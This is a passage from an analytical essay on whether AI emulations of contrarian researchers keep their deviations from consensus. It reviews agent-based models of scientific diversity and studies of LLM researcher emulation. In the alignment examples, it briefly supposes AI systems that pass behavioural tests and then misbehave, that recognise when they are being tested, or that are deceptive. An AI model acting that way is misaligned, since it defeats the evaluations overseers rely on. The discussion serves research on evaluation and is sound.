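Ambition also helps less when a method needs a critical mass. If all 100 chemists use method I, each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. A chemist who switches to method II alone has about a 0.04% chance, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can take a whole group along. With these figures, 21 chemists would have to switch together before each had a better chance than if everyone had stayed. Any one of them could then do better still by switching back, so the director would have to keep the group together.

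These results don't depend much on the assumption that only one method can succeed. If the methods in the first example succeed or fail independently, the best split is 64 workers on method I and 36 on method II, which raises the chance of success from 0.497 to 0.566. This gain is less than half of the original because some of method II's successes are now redundant, but keeping just 4 workers on method II still preserves about 25% of the smaller gain.

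The calculation treats each emulation as either wholly faithful or wholly reverted. Forty emulations that each spent a tenth of their time on method II would count the same as four full-time workers, provided that such small amounts of effort can be combined into useful work.

Emulations are easy to copy, so a community that loses nine in ten dissenters to reversion could start with ten times as many, but this works only if they revert at random. In the model, 410 emulated dissenters would then leave 41 on method II. If an unfamiliar problem makes every copy revert, nobody will be left on method II, however many copies the community runs.

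### Rival theories are a harder case

The chemists were choosing between methods, and a contrarian often holds a theory that the field considers false. Kitcher has a version for this case too. Two rival theories have probabilities q1 and q2 of being true, which add up to 1, and both face unsolved problems. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u1. If everyone works on the false one, it loses u1. If the community divides its effort and the true theory solves its problems, the community gains a smaller amount, u2, and otherwise it gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory solves its problems once enough people work on it. Dividing is better when:

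**p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1**

Kitcher had nearly equal theories in mind, such as phlogiston at 49% and Lavoisier's chemistry at 51%. The right-hand side is then only 0.02 × u1, and dividing researchers between the theories is almost always better. If the minority theory has a probability of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × u1, and dividing is better only if p is above 0.9 and u2 is above 0.9 × u1. So this model gives little support to contrarians whose views really are very unlikely to be true.

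That is partly because the model treats dividing a community's effort as the same loss, u2 instead of u1, however few people work on the second theory, as long as they are enough to give it a fair chance. In practice, du Toit's work on continental drift took up one geologist's time. The model also assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, so it can't represent a persuasive dissenter who is wrong.

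### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects before they choose, but the simulated scientists in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) have to discover them as they go. The simulation represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn by taking it. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but there are two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat part and see only the squares next to them.

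Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of simulated scientist. Controls climb when they can and ignore what others have done. Followers prefer adjacent squares that somebody has already visited, while mavericks prefer unvisited ones. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never found both.

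A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the valuable squares, and adding 10 mavericks raised this to 28%. The same 10 mavericks added less to a community of 100 followers. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks were exploring on their own and also helping followers who had got stuck. If they were right, reversion would do more harm than the extension of Kitcher's model suggests, because the community would also lose the discoveries each dissenter would have helped others make.

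The conclusion rested on programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the original code. Followers should have moved to a visited square only if it was better than their current one, but the code also let them move to equally good squares. A follower alone on the flat part took one step, then stepped back because the square behind it now counted as visited, and repeated this forever. The controls had a different fault, standing still 98% of the time on flat ground.

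Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers and counted the two groups' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% with 50 mavericks present, so the mavericks did not help them. All of the improvement came from squares the mavericks explored themselves.

On this landscape, the repaired controls, who paid no attention to their colleagues, also did better than the mavericks, who deliberately avoided their colleagues' work. A hundred controls took 42 rounds on average to find both peaks and had covered 67% of the valuable squares after 200 rounds. A hundred mavericks took 54 rounds and covered 37%.

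The shape of the landscape also matters. Alexander and colleagues tested a more complicated landscape, in which a scientist holds a long list of yes-or-no beliefs and the value of each belief depends on several of the others. Copying one another's improvements made almost no difference when similar combinations of beliefs had unrelated values. When similar combinations had similar values, copying cut the search from about 995 steps to 253 in one typical setting. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a real research topic resembles. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, likewise found in an extended version of the grid model that diversity helps only when the problem is difficult enough.

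Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objects that Weisberg and Muldoon's original results, in which mavericks heavily outperform followers, imply that every scientist should be a maverick and so don't support dividing the work. Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture only by adding the assumption that mavericks cost more, since they can't borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbours. That assumption may be weaker for emulations, because an emulated maverick costs about as much to run as an emulated follower, although its experiments may still be more expensive.

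Thoma traces the problem to implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model, with explorers who look for new approaches and extractors who develop the approaches others have found. In this model a mixture does help, but the benefit disappears if scientists are too inflexible in choosing new topics and too ignorant of work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more they gain from dividing the work. An explorer's discovery is of little use to extractors who never hear of it or can't change direction. Preserving a contrarian's deviations is therefore only part of the task, because other researchers must also be able to take them up.

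A maverick in these simulations is also much simpler than a contrarian researcher. It has no beliefs or standards of evidence, only a rule to prefer what nobody has tried. A builder could give that rule to a generic AI researcher, so a community that wanted only untried approaches from its dissenters would have little reason to emulate particular people. A real contrarian may have good reasons to return to an approach that everyone else has tried and dropped. Alexander and colleagues point out that if scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, a maverick that avoids everything already tried can miss a valuable approach that an earlier scientist failed to recognise.

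### How long disagreement should last

A community can wrongly abandon a good approach after a few misleading results. Suppose doctors know that the standard treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one actually cures 55%. If they try the new treatment on 20 patients, it has about a one-in-four chance of curing 9 or fewer. If every doctor reads that result and goes back to the standard treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

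Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, models a community in this position. Each scientist repeatedly uses whichever option currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Once they and those colleagues have given up an option, they learn nothing more about it. Zollman found two ways to keep a community from settling before enough evidence has come in. One is to limit the information that scientists receive from each other, so that a single unlucky result doesn't persuade all of them at once. The other is to give them extreme initial beliefs, so that some of them persist with an option through a run of bad results. Either works by itself, but with both, the disagreement never ends, and the community does worse than with only one.

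An emulation that reverts to the consensus loses the second of these protections, the extreme initial belief. The first may be missing too, since a thousand emulations built on the same language model start with much the same information. A community of them would risk settling on a view too early, and each would report its agreement under a different researcher's name.

But Zollman's result also counts against an emulation that is faithful to a dissenter's belief but not to their willingness to give it up. Publications usually leave out what would have changed the dissenter's mind, so an emulation could keep a dispute going long after the person would have conceded. R's emulation should keep doubting behavioural tests after one impressive result, but not after every one of her objections has been answered.

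The claim about limiting information is the less secure part of Zollman's work. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, note that earlier critics had removed the harm from communication by slightly changing a few of the model's settings. Borg and colleagues built a different simulation, in which each theory is a branching set of arguments. Simulated scientists explore the arguments, discover attacks on them from rival theories, and look for replies. They switch to a rival theory if their own falls too far behind in its number of defended arguments.

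In Borg and colleagues' model, sharing more information was generally useful or at least harmless. Groups that shared nothing outside their own circle did worst, and the groups that shared most were often the fastest. This may be partly because the model's scientists respond to bad news about a theory by looking for a defence instead of simply lowering their opinion of it. The standard of success was also easier to meet. A run succeeded if no theory ended with more scientists than the best one, whereas Zollman required everyone to reach the better option. The more general idea that temporary diversity helps has held up across several kinds of model, so the argument for stubborn dissenters is stronger than the argument for keeping scientists ignorant of one another's results.

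### Random leaps and ready-made rivals

In the models so far, the community chooses among approaches or theories that already exist. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) lets scientists propose new hypotheses. The truth is one of 14 statistical models, each describing how up to three factors combine to produce an outcome. At every step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a model and tests it against the current consensus on new data, and the better-scoring model becomes the consensus.

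The simulated scientists follow different strategies. Tess, the theory tester, proposes models one factor away from the consensus. Bo, the boundary tester, adds interactions between factors to the consensus model. Mave, the maverick, ignores the consensus and picks one of the 14 possible models at random. In some runs, Rey also repeats the previous experiment. Devezer and colleagues found that innovative research like Mave's speeds up the discovery of the true model. But they also wanted the community to stay with the true model once it had found it, spend much of its time there, and get results that others could reproduce. Populations with an equal mixture of scientists did best across these goals taken together.

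Mave does well because there are so few candidate models. If she were the only scientist and every test gave the right verdict, she would need about 14 proposals on average to find the true one. With 14 million candidates she would need about 14 million, and a scientist who improved the consensus step by step might well find it sooner. The simulation also guarantees that the true model is among the candidates. Its result is therefore evidence for jumping away from the consensus when the possibilities are few and the tests are good. It tells us less about contrarians, because their departures from the field follow from their beliefs and standards and are not random like Mave's. An emulation that retained a contrarian's good judgement should beat Mave when there are many possibilities, but if the contrarian's judgement is bad, the community would be better off with Mave.

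Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) use a more recent model to examine whether one researcher could keep rival theories in mind, so that a community wouldn't need a separate dissenter for each. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* starts from Feyerabend's case for keeping rival theories. Its pluralist agents hold two theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen, which differ mainly on whether a burning solid should lose or gain mass. They keep a set of predictions for each theory and separately record how strongly they favour it over the other. Monist agents see the same evidence but have only one set of estimates, which they adjust as results arrive.

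In the first experiment, 16 agents saw evidence for a loss of mass until the researchers reversed the signal at round 80. The pluralists became uncertain for a while and then switched to the oxygen theory. Monists only shift their estimates in response to such evidence, and nothing shows that their explanation has changed.

In a second experiment, eight agents observed how much gas the burning material absorbed and the other eight observed its mass. When they told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system meant to help science should be able to hold several theories at once, and communicate both its beliefs within each theory and how strongly it supports that theory.

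R's emulation might describe her theory accurately when asked what the theory predicts, but still favour the field's theory when it has to recommend a plan. It would pass a test of its knowledge of her views even though it had lost the deviation that mattered. Detecting the reversion would require asking which theory it would act on.

A generic AI researcher that held rival theories, as Hallgren and colleagues propose, might make some emulated dissenters unnecessary. It wouldn't need to imitate Priestley to notice a result that Lavoisier's theory couldn't explain. But Hallgren and colleagues gave their agents both theories at the start, in fixed form, and the agents could only adjust their estimates and their support, so none of them could have thought of oxygen if it hadn't been on the list.

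## Why reversion harms search more than averaging

How much a community loses when emulations revert depends on what it does with their answers. It might average them into one estimate, as a forecasting panel does, or compare them and act on the best, as a laboratory does when it chooses one research idea from many. Severe reversion usually ruins the search for a best answer, though an average can remain useful.

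### Averaging three answers

For averages there is an exact result, the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states it for any group of people predicting the same number:

**squared error of the average = mean squared individual error − variance of the answers**

It holds because each person's error is the difference between their answer and the group's average, plus the error of that average. When we square these errors and take their mean, the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero. That leaves the variance of the answers plus the squared error of the average. The result doesn't depend on how people arrived at their answers.

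Suppose the truth is 13 and three researchers answer 4, 9 and 14, which average 9. Their emulations revert towards 9 and keep a fifth of each deviation, so they answer 8, 9 and 10.

| | Researchers | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4, 9, 14 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Mean squared individual error | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Variance of the answers | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Squared error of the average | 16 | 16 |
| Squared error of the best answer | 1 | 9 |

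The average is exactly as good as before. The mean squared error of the individual emulations is nearly half that of the people, so someone who scored them one by one might conclude that the emulations were better. But all of that improvement comes from the emulation of the researcher who answered 4. The researcher who answered 14 was almost right, and their emulation is off by 3.

Reversion does not harm search when there is no useful outlier to lose. Page applies the theorem to seven forecasts of the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. The mean squared error was 137.3 and the variance was 102.9, so the average of the forecasts had an error of 34.4, while the best single forecast had an error of 75. If each forecaster had kept only a fifth of their deviation from the average, the mean individual error would have dropped to 38.5, and the best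 forecast would also have improved. Similarly, if the truth had been 10 in the example of the three researchers, one of the emulations would have been exactly right, and none of the researchers would have been.

Page concludes from the theorem that diversity matters as much as individual ability. The equation gives the two terms equal weight, but reversion changes both at once, and the changes cancel each other out.

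They cancel only if the emulations all revert to the group's average by the same fraction. If they revert instead to the model's habitual answer, say 6, the three answers become 5.6, 6.6 and 7.6, and the squared error of their average rises from 16 to 41. If only the researcher who said 14 reverts to 9, because the question is far from anything that person wrote about, the squared error of the average rises to 32. The exact equation also requires squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that a weaker claim holds for many other measures of error: the average is better, in expectation, than an answer picked at random.

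Averaging makes poor use of a contrarian even when the emulation is perfect. If R, who would spend 10% of the checking budget on behavioural tests, joins a panel with nine colleagues who would each spend 80%, the panel's average is 73%. If R's emulation reverts completely to the consensus, the average rises to 80%, so losing a 70-point disagreement moves the decision by only 7 points.

### The best of ten

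In research, one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones. Reversion reduces the variance in the quality of ideas, which is one of four things that Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, say determine how good a group's chosen idea will be. The others are the average quality of the ideas, their number, and the group's ability to tell which are good.

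Suppose ten researchers each propose an idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution. The best of ten independent draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If reversion pulls the quality of every idea towards the mean, leaving a share w of its deviation, then:

**expected advantage of the best of ten = 1.54 × w standard deviations**

The advantage falls from 1.54 to 0.77 at w = 0.5 and to 0.31 at w = 0.2. Running more emulations is a poor way to make up for the loss. Getting back to 1.54 would take more than 500 independent ideas at w = 0.5 and tens of trillions at w = 0.2.

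The calculation assumes the ideas' qualities are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, because the researchers share training or the emulations share a language model, the advantage starts at 1.09 instead of 1.54.

It also assumes that quality shrinks in proportion to the deviation, but a half-reverted idea may be worth much less than half as much as the original. Suppose an idea is useful only if it is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean. Ten faithful emulations have about a 21% chance of producing one. At w = 0.5, an idea must start at least 4 standard deviations above the mean to be useful after reversion, and the chance falls to about 0.03%.

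Contrarians' ideas may be worse than the consensus on average, in which case reversion improves the typical idea. But with ten contrarians to choose from, the best idea still beats the consensus on average as long as the mean of their ideas is less than 1.54 standard deviations below it. If the mean is lower than that, the community does better when they revert.

### Diverse groups and able groups

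A stronger claim about diversity would justify protecting a contrarian's deviations even if the contrarian were less able than other researchers. Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), found that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Their explanation was that the best performers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

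Hong and Page's simulation has 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a value. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. There are 6,840 possible solvers. A team of ten chosen at random found higher values than a team of the ten that had done best alone. Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was supposed to explain why.

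In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated, and gives a counterexample in which two positions have equal values. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she argues that it is then trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always find the best position and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

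Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 rolls almost certainly includes all six. A team of the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls is almost certainly 50 copies of the single best one, and under the theorem's assumptions, 50 copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a team that includes every solver with a team of copies of one solver, and Thompson points out that no employer chooses between those.

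Someone running emulations might, however, run fifty copies of one admired researcher. The copies would vary somewhat between runs and could divide up the work, so they would do better than Thompson's clones, but they would still share most of that person's mistakes. Fifty emulations of different people who had all reverted to the field's consensus would have much the same problem.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes the explanation. When she made teams of ten as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She attributes the random teams' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search algorithms. The values in the simulation are also random, so a high value doesn't help predict the values near it. On smoother landscapes, where a solver's skill carries over from one place to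 another, teams of the best performers tend to win.

Later critics have mostly agreed with her. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the theorem's conclusion is a product of its premises and offers an opposing theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that Hong and Page's models don't give reliable evidence of when it does. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity tended to matter more for estimating quantities, and ability more for hard technical problems.

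None of this affects the best-of-ten calculation, which depends only on the ideas varying in quality and on someone being able to identify the best one. But it removes a reason for wanting contrarians who are merely different. Page himself requires that all the problem solvers be competent, and he warns that an organisation needs some way to identify useful perspectives. For example, someone trying to reduce a car's fuel consumption will probably find it useful to think about the weight of its parts, but not their colour.

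### Whether anyone would recognise the best answer

Hong and Page's solvers know the value of any position they look at, but researchers have to guess the value of the ideas they choose between. If they guess badly, a contrarian's best idea may go unused even if the emulation reproduces it perfectly.

Girotra and colleagues tested how well people generate ideas and pick the best ones. They had 44 students, in groups of four, invent products for the student market. Under one arrangement the group worked together for 30 minutes, and under the other its members worked alone for the first 10. Each group then ranked its own five best ideas, and separate panels rated all 443 ideas. Working alone first produced about three times as many ideas, and better ones. But the correlation between the groups' rankings and the panels' ratings was below 0.2. Among the ideas the groups chose, the advantage of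 working alone first was no longer statistically significant for business value, though it remained significant for students' willingness to buy.

If judgements and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, the chosen idea has a fraction r of the best-of-ten advantage. Poor judgement can therefore reduce the advantage as much as severe reversion does. At r = 0.2, the advantage is 0.31 standard deviations, the same as a perfect judge would get from emulations with a retention of 0.2.

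The two losses also compound, because reverted ideas are closer together and harder to tell apart. Suppose a judge's errors are as large as the original spread in quality. Choosing from ten faithful emulations then gains 1.09 standard deviations on average, while choosing from ten with a retention of 0.2 gains 0.06. Keeping 20% of the deviations therefore preserves less than 6% of the gain. A much worse judge would gain little even from faithful emulations, so the objection about recognition is a good reason to expect less from contrarians in fields where people judge ideas badly.

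Alignment research includes work of both kinds. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of evaluating work. Some tasks have a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, people can run experiments, test predictions and check proofs, and they have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, their record is much weaker, and disagreements last a long time.

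Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate it about as well as biology or physics. But he classes other work as conceptual: criticising approaches that nobody can test yet, identifying threats, setting overall strategy and clarifying what agency is. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had argued for ten years about whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was right, and couldn't work it out even though both were honest. Mathematics helps only in part, because anyone competent can check a proof about an ideal reasoner, but whether the definitions capture what people mean by reasoning is again a conceptual question. MIRI did much of its work in this area, so recognising good work is likely to be a serious problem for emulations of its researchers.

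Consulting more people may not help. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where someone who has the right answer can't easily prove it to the others.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than this might suggest. He thinks that human judgement carries some information even in conceptual research, and that large amounts of automated experimental work could improve how people evaluate conceptual work. Some questions also become testable over time. People could once only argue about ideas on deceptive AI systems, for example, but can now partly test them by experiment. So an outlying answer that nobody can assess today may still be worth recording.

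### When a community can use an outlying answer

How much reversion harms a search depends largely on how the contrarian's answer can be checked. If R's emulation describes a way for a system to pass a particular behavioural test and misbehave afterwards, the laboratory can build an example and test it. If it claims that the agents' internals will show them recognising tests, interpretability researchers can look, though this will take longer. In both cases it doesn't matter that most of the field would have disagreed beforehand, and if the claim holds up, the laboratory would have missed a discovery had the emulation reverted.

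A community can also act on an outlying answer without recognising its merit, if the answer is easy to try. The chemists in Kitcher's model didn't have to know in advance which method would reveal the structure of their molecule, because using a method would show whether it worked. Trying answers out doesn't help with a decision such as how much evidence to require before releasing a system, where a mistake might be irreversible.

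For such decisions, people may have to judge an answer by its source. Carlsmith considers training an AI system to imitate a top researcher, Bob, and trusting it to act like Bob even where nobody can evaluate the output. He leaves open whether this would work, but thinks people can investigate it by testing the system's behaviour. Trusting the system would require evidence that it still answers as Bob would on unfamiliar questions, because an answer that had reverted to the field's consensus would look plausible to most evaluators.

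R's recommendation to spend only 10% of the budget on behavioural tests is an answer of this kind. A laboratory that can't test it, can't afford to try it and has no particular reason to trust R will probably average her view with everyone else's. Even a perfect emulation of her would then change the share spent on behavioural tests by only 7 percentage points.

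## How much of a researcher survives on a new problem

The case against emulating contrarians assumes that an emulation loses most of a person's deviation from the field's consensus on problems the person never worked on. Gu and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using each AI researcher's held-out latest topic. They didn't measure this deviation, but they did run the same models without any researcher's papers, which gives a fair idea of what a generic AI researcher would have produced.

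### AI researchers and their next topic

The main results cover 100 of the 217 researchers, all of them prominent, with about 19 first-author papers each. PhD students extracted the passages on background, motivation, approach and solution from every paper's introduction. The held-out topic was typically about two years more recent than the earlier ones.

Each model then worked on the held-out topic with no papers, with papers by randomly chosen other researchers, or with the researcher's own papers on either earlier topics or the new topic. In a final run, it saw the researcher's actual reasoning, which shows roughly how high a score was possible. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, scored how closely each answer matched the researcher's real text, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (highly consistent).

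| What the model read | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's papers | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Other researchers' papers | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| The researcher's papers on the new topic | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.72 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning | 3.63 | 3.83 | 3.86 | 3.99 |

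An emulated researcher facing a new problem can draw only on the papers on earlier topics. All four models matched the researcher's real work slightly less closely with those papers than without any. GPT-5.1, the best-scoring model, scored 3.62 with the papers and 3.64 without. Gaps that small could be chance, but there is no sign that the papers helped.

Gu and colleagues view this result more positively because they compare it with the score for other researchers' papers, which was 3.49 for GPT-5.1. The comparison shows that the models' answers depend on whose papers they read. But other researchers' papers made the answers worse, so doing better than that is a weak test. Someone deciding whether to emulate R needs to know whether the emulation would come closer to her than a generic AI researcher would, and on this measure it wouldn't.

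For GPT-5.1, papers on the new topic closed a little under a quarter of the gap between no papers and the actual reasoning. For Llama 3.1, they closed just over half of it. Papers on earlier topics closed none of it for either model. This is consistent with retention falling as problems get further from what the person wrote about.

Two things may have inflated the scores of the models that read none of the researcher's papers. An influential researcher's approach partly becomes the field's usual approach, so a model can reproduce it without knowing whose it was. The models may also have seen some of the held-out papers in training. Neither would help as much with an obscure contrarian, so that person's own papers would have more room to improve on the generic answer. Reading the papers also lowered the score by less in GPT-5.1 (0.02) than in Llama 3.1 (0.09), and a stronger model might gain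 slightly from reading them.

GPT-5-nano also scored five features of how a researcher thinks, such as their usual premises and the trade-offs they prefer. Reading the researcher's earlier papers raised the average score across the five by at most 0.05. The feature that matters most for contrarians is whether an answer avoids approaches the researcher has criticised. The researcher's own papers raised this score for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.21, while other researchers' papers lowered it. R's emulation might therefore avoid behavioural tests, even if it couldn't predict what she would do instead. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who wants to emulate a dissenter, but avoiding a method takes little insight when the model has just read an attack on it.

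### Copying the person's old methods

Three PhD students also judged a sample of the outputs, one for each of the 100 researchers. When GPT-5.1 had read the researcher's papers on earlier topics, they judged that it carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases, seemed to try and fail in 38%, only imitated the researcher's earlier work in 51%, and produced something unrelated to how the researcher thinks in 9%. A large version of Qwen 3 had no successes. Even with papers on the new topic, GPT-5.1 succeeded in only 4% of cases.

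These figures are rough. The raters' agreement was moderate, at 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without ratings of the researchers' genuine text, it is also hard to know how close to 100% a perfect emulation would have come. But the automatic scores were much higher, with GPT-5-nano giving the same model, with the same kind of reading material, an average of 4.2 out of 5 on the five features of thinking. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, but GPT-5-nano seems to have scored generously.

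Only the 9% of outputs that raters judged to have no relation to the researcher look like a complete reversion to the field's consensus. About half failed in another way, by reusing techniques or experimental set-ups from the researcher's old papers on a problem that may have called for something else. In one example, the researcher's earlier papers habitually started from the objective of a task and avoided shallow shortcuts. The models interpreted the new task correctly, but then borrowed specific methods from those papers.

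Suppose R once discovered that a model was deceptive by comparing its internal activity on pairs of prompts. An emulation that copies her might propose the same comparison for a thousand cooperating agents, although R herself would probably have seen that the problem was more likely to be in the messages between them. The proposal would look like R's and differ from the field's usual advice, so it would score well on a test that measured only distance from the consensus. In the retention formula, most of the damage would count as error.

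Gu and colleagues tried to do better with small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. When they added personality traits to the prompt, the similarity scores were about the same as with no papers. Instructions based on psychological theories of problem-solving raised Qwen's score from 3.41 to 3.64 but Llama's only from 3.22 to 3.24. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from better general reasoning, since such instructions could help a model with anyone's problem. Testing this would require combining the same instructions with someone else's papers.

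Training had less effect. Separate weights for each researcher changed the similarity score by 0.02 or less compared with the untrained model. A single model trained on all the researchers, with a profile to identify each one, shared more words with the real papers, but its similarity score fell to 3.03 for Llama and 2.99 for Qwen. Gu and colleagues suspect that training on many people at once averages out what is particular to each. If so, a model trained on a whole research community should learn the community's vocabulary before any individual's judgement.

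### Choosing the next paper

Results look better when the model only has to recognise a researcher's next step. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that stores a scientist's papers with summaries of how their interests changed and a map of the concepts they use. Its benchmark, Sci-Twin, covers 200 randomly chosen authors from many sciences, each with 30 to 60 publications. Given an author's recent papers, the model has to pick which of ten summaries describes the author's next paper.

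With the full system, the language model Qwen3-14B chose correctly 49.3% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 52.4%. Without any memory of the author, they scored 37.4% and 42.1%, already about four times chance. So memory of the author's past work added 10 to 12 percentage points.

This is evidence that a record of someone's work helps to predict what they do next. But people mostly keep working on related things, so a model can often find the next paper by looking for familiar subjects. Persistent dissenters may be especially easy to predict this way. Anyone who knew Alexander du Toit's earlier work would have guessed that his next paper would be about the geology of the southern continents. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can predict what a researcher will conclude from new evidence. It also doesn't adjust for what other scientists in the field would have done, so predicting a conventional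 next paper counts as much as predicting an eccentric one.

*MirrorMind* cites the geneticist Barbara McClintock as a reason to model individuals, because she discovered "jumping genes" through decades of observations that often went against mainstream views. A random sample of authors will contain few people like her.

Having the model write its prediction instead of choosing one removes some of these problems but introduces another. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a research community's papers up to a given month and propose five ideas, then checked whether papers from the following months matched any of them. When GPT-4.1 worked from a short summary of recent papers, at least one idea matched in 75.6% of cases. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 94.9%.

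A separate assessment found that the smaller model's forecasts were broader, and a broad idea can match many papers. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the model's lead came from this, but it probably didn't understand the field better. They were forecasting what a whole community would do, so their results don't measure emulation, but a vague emulation could benefit in the same way. "R will look for better evidence of safety in multi-agent systems" would match nearly anything she or her opponents might write.

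Whether a forecast precisely matches a later paper depends on details that a summary easily loses. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the forecast described an automated search for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, in which the system plans its tactics over several turns. One later paper matched because its system chose among seven predefined attacks, but another on the same problem did not match because its system discovered its own strategies. Two researchers who disagree may differ on a detail like this while sharing a topic and most of their vocabulary.

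### Daniel Dennett on familiar questions

The best-known attempt to imitate one distinctive thinker used a model that is now several generations old. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his views on consciousness and free will. They asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, taking four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. They then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's own answer from the five.

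GPT-3 imitated Dennett impressively for such a weak model. According to the account in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his real answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy were close to chance. If the experts either recognised the real answer or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 39% of cases.

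Dennett held some views that many philosophers reject, so the result suggests that fine-tuning can preserve unusual opinions to some degree. But the questions were on themes from across his work, where the model had plenty of evidence about what he thought, so a failure to generalise to a new problem would hardly have shown. The experts were also judging which answer sounded most like Dennett, and an answer can sound like him while reaching a conclusion he would have rejected.

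### Survey respondents and their deviations

Researchers have measured how emulations lose a person's differences from the average most carefully in surveys. Thousands of people answer the same survey question, which gives an average answer that research problems usually lack. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.734 that the same model achieved with no information about the person.

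Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these twins together with models from three other datasets and showed why earlier results had looked good. On one test, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as people reproducing their own earlier answers. But predicting the average human answer for everyone scored 92.6% on the same measure, and it beat the language model in all four datasets. An emulator that always gave the field's answer would also score well on a panel of mostly conventional researchers, and would fail only on people like R.

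Ahn and colleagues examined what the twins had learned about individuals by subtracting the average answer to each question and analyzing only the deviations. In one dataset, people had answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, so differences that persisted could be separated from noise. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in the deviations, and no twin could be expected to predict it.

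The stable part has two components. The *person signal*, someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people, accounted for 6.4% of the variance. The *person-by-item signal*, the rest of their stable deviation on a particular question, accounted for 54.8%. The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so much of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

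The person signal is a little like R being more sceptical than her colleagues about most things. The person-by-item signal is like her being sceptical of behavioural tests in particular while trusting evidence about a system's internals. If emulated researchers are like these twins, an emulation will capture that someone is a sceptic more easily than it will capture what they are sceptical about. It might then object to every proposal in R's name, including the ones she would have liked.

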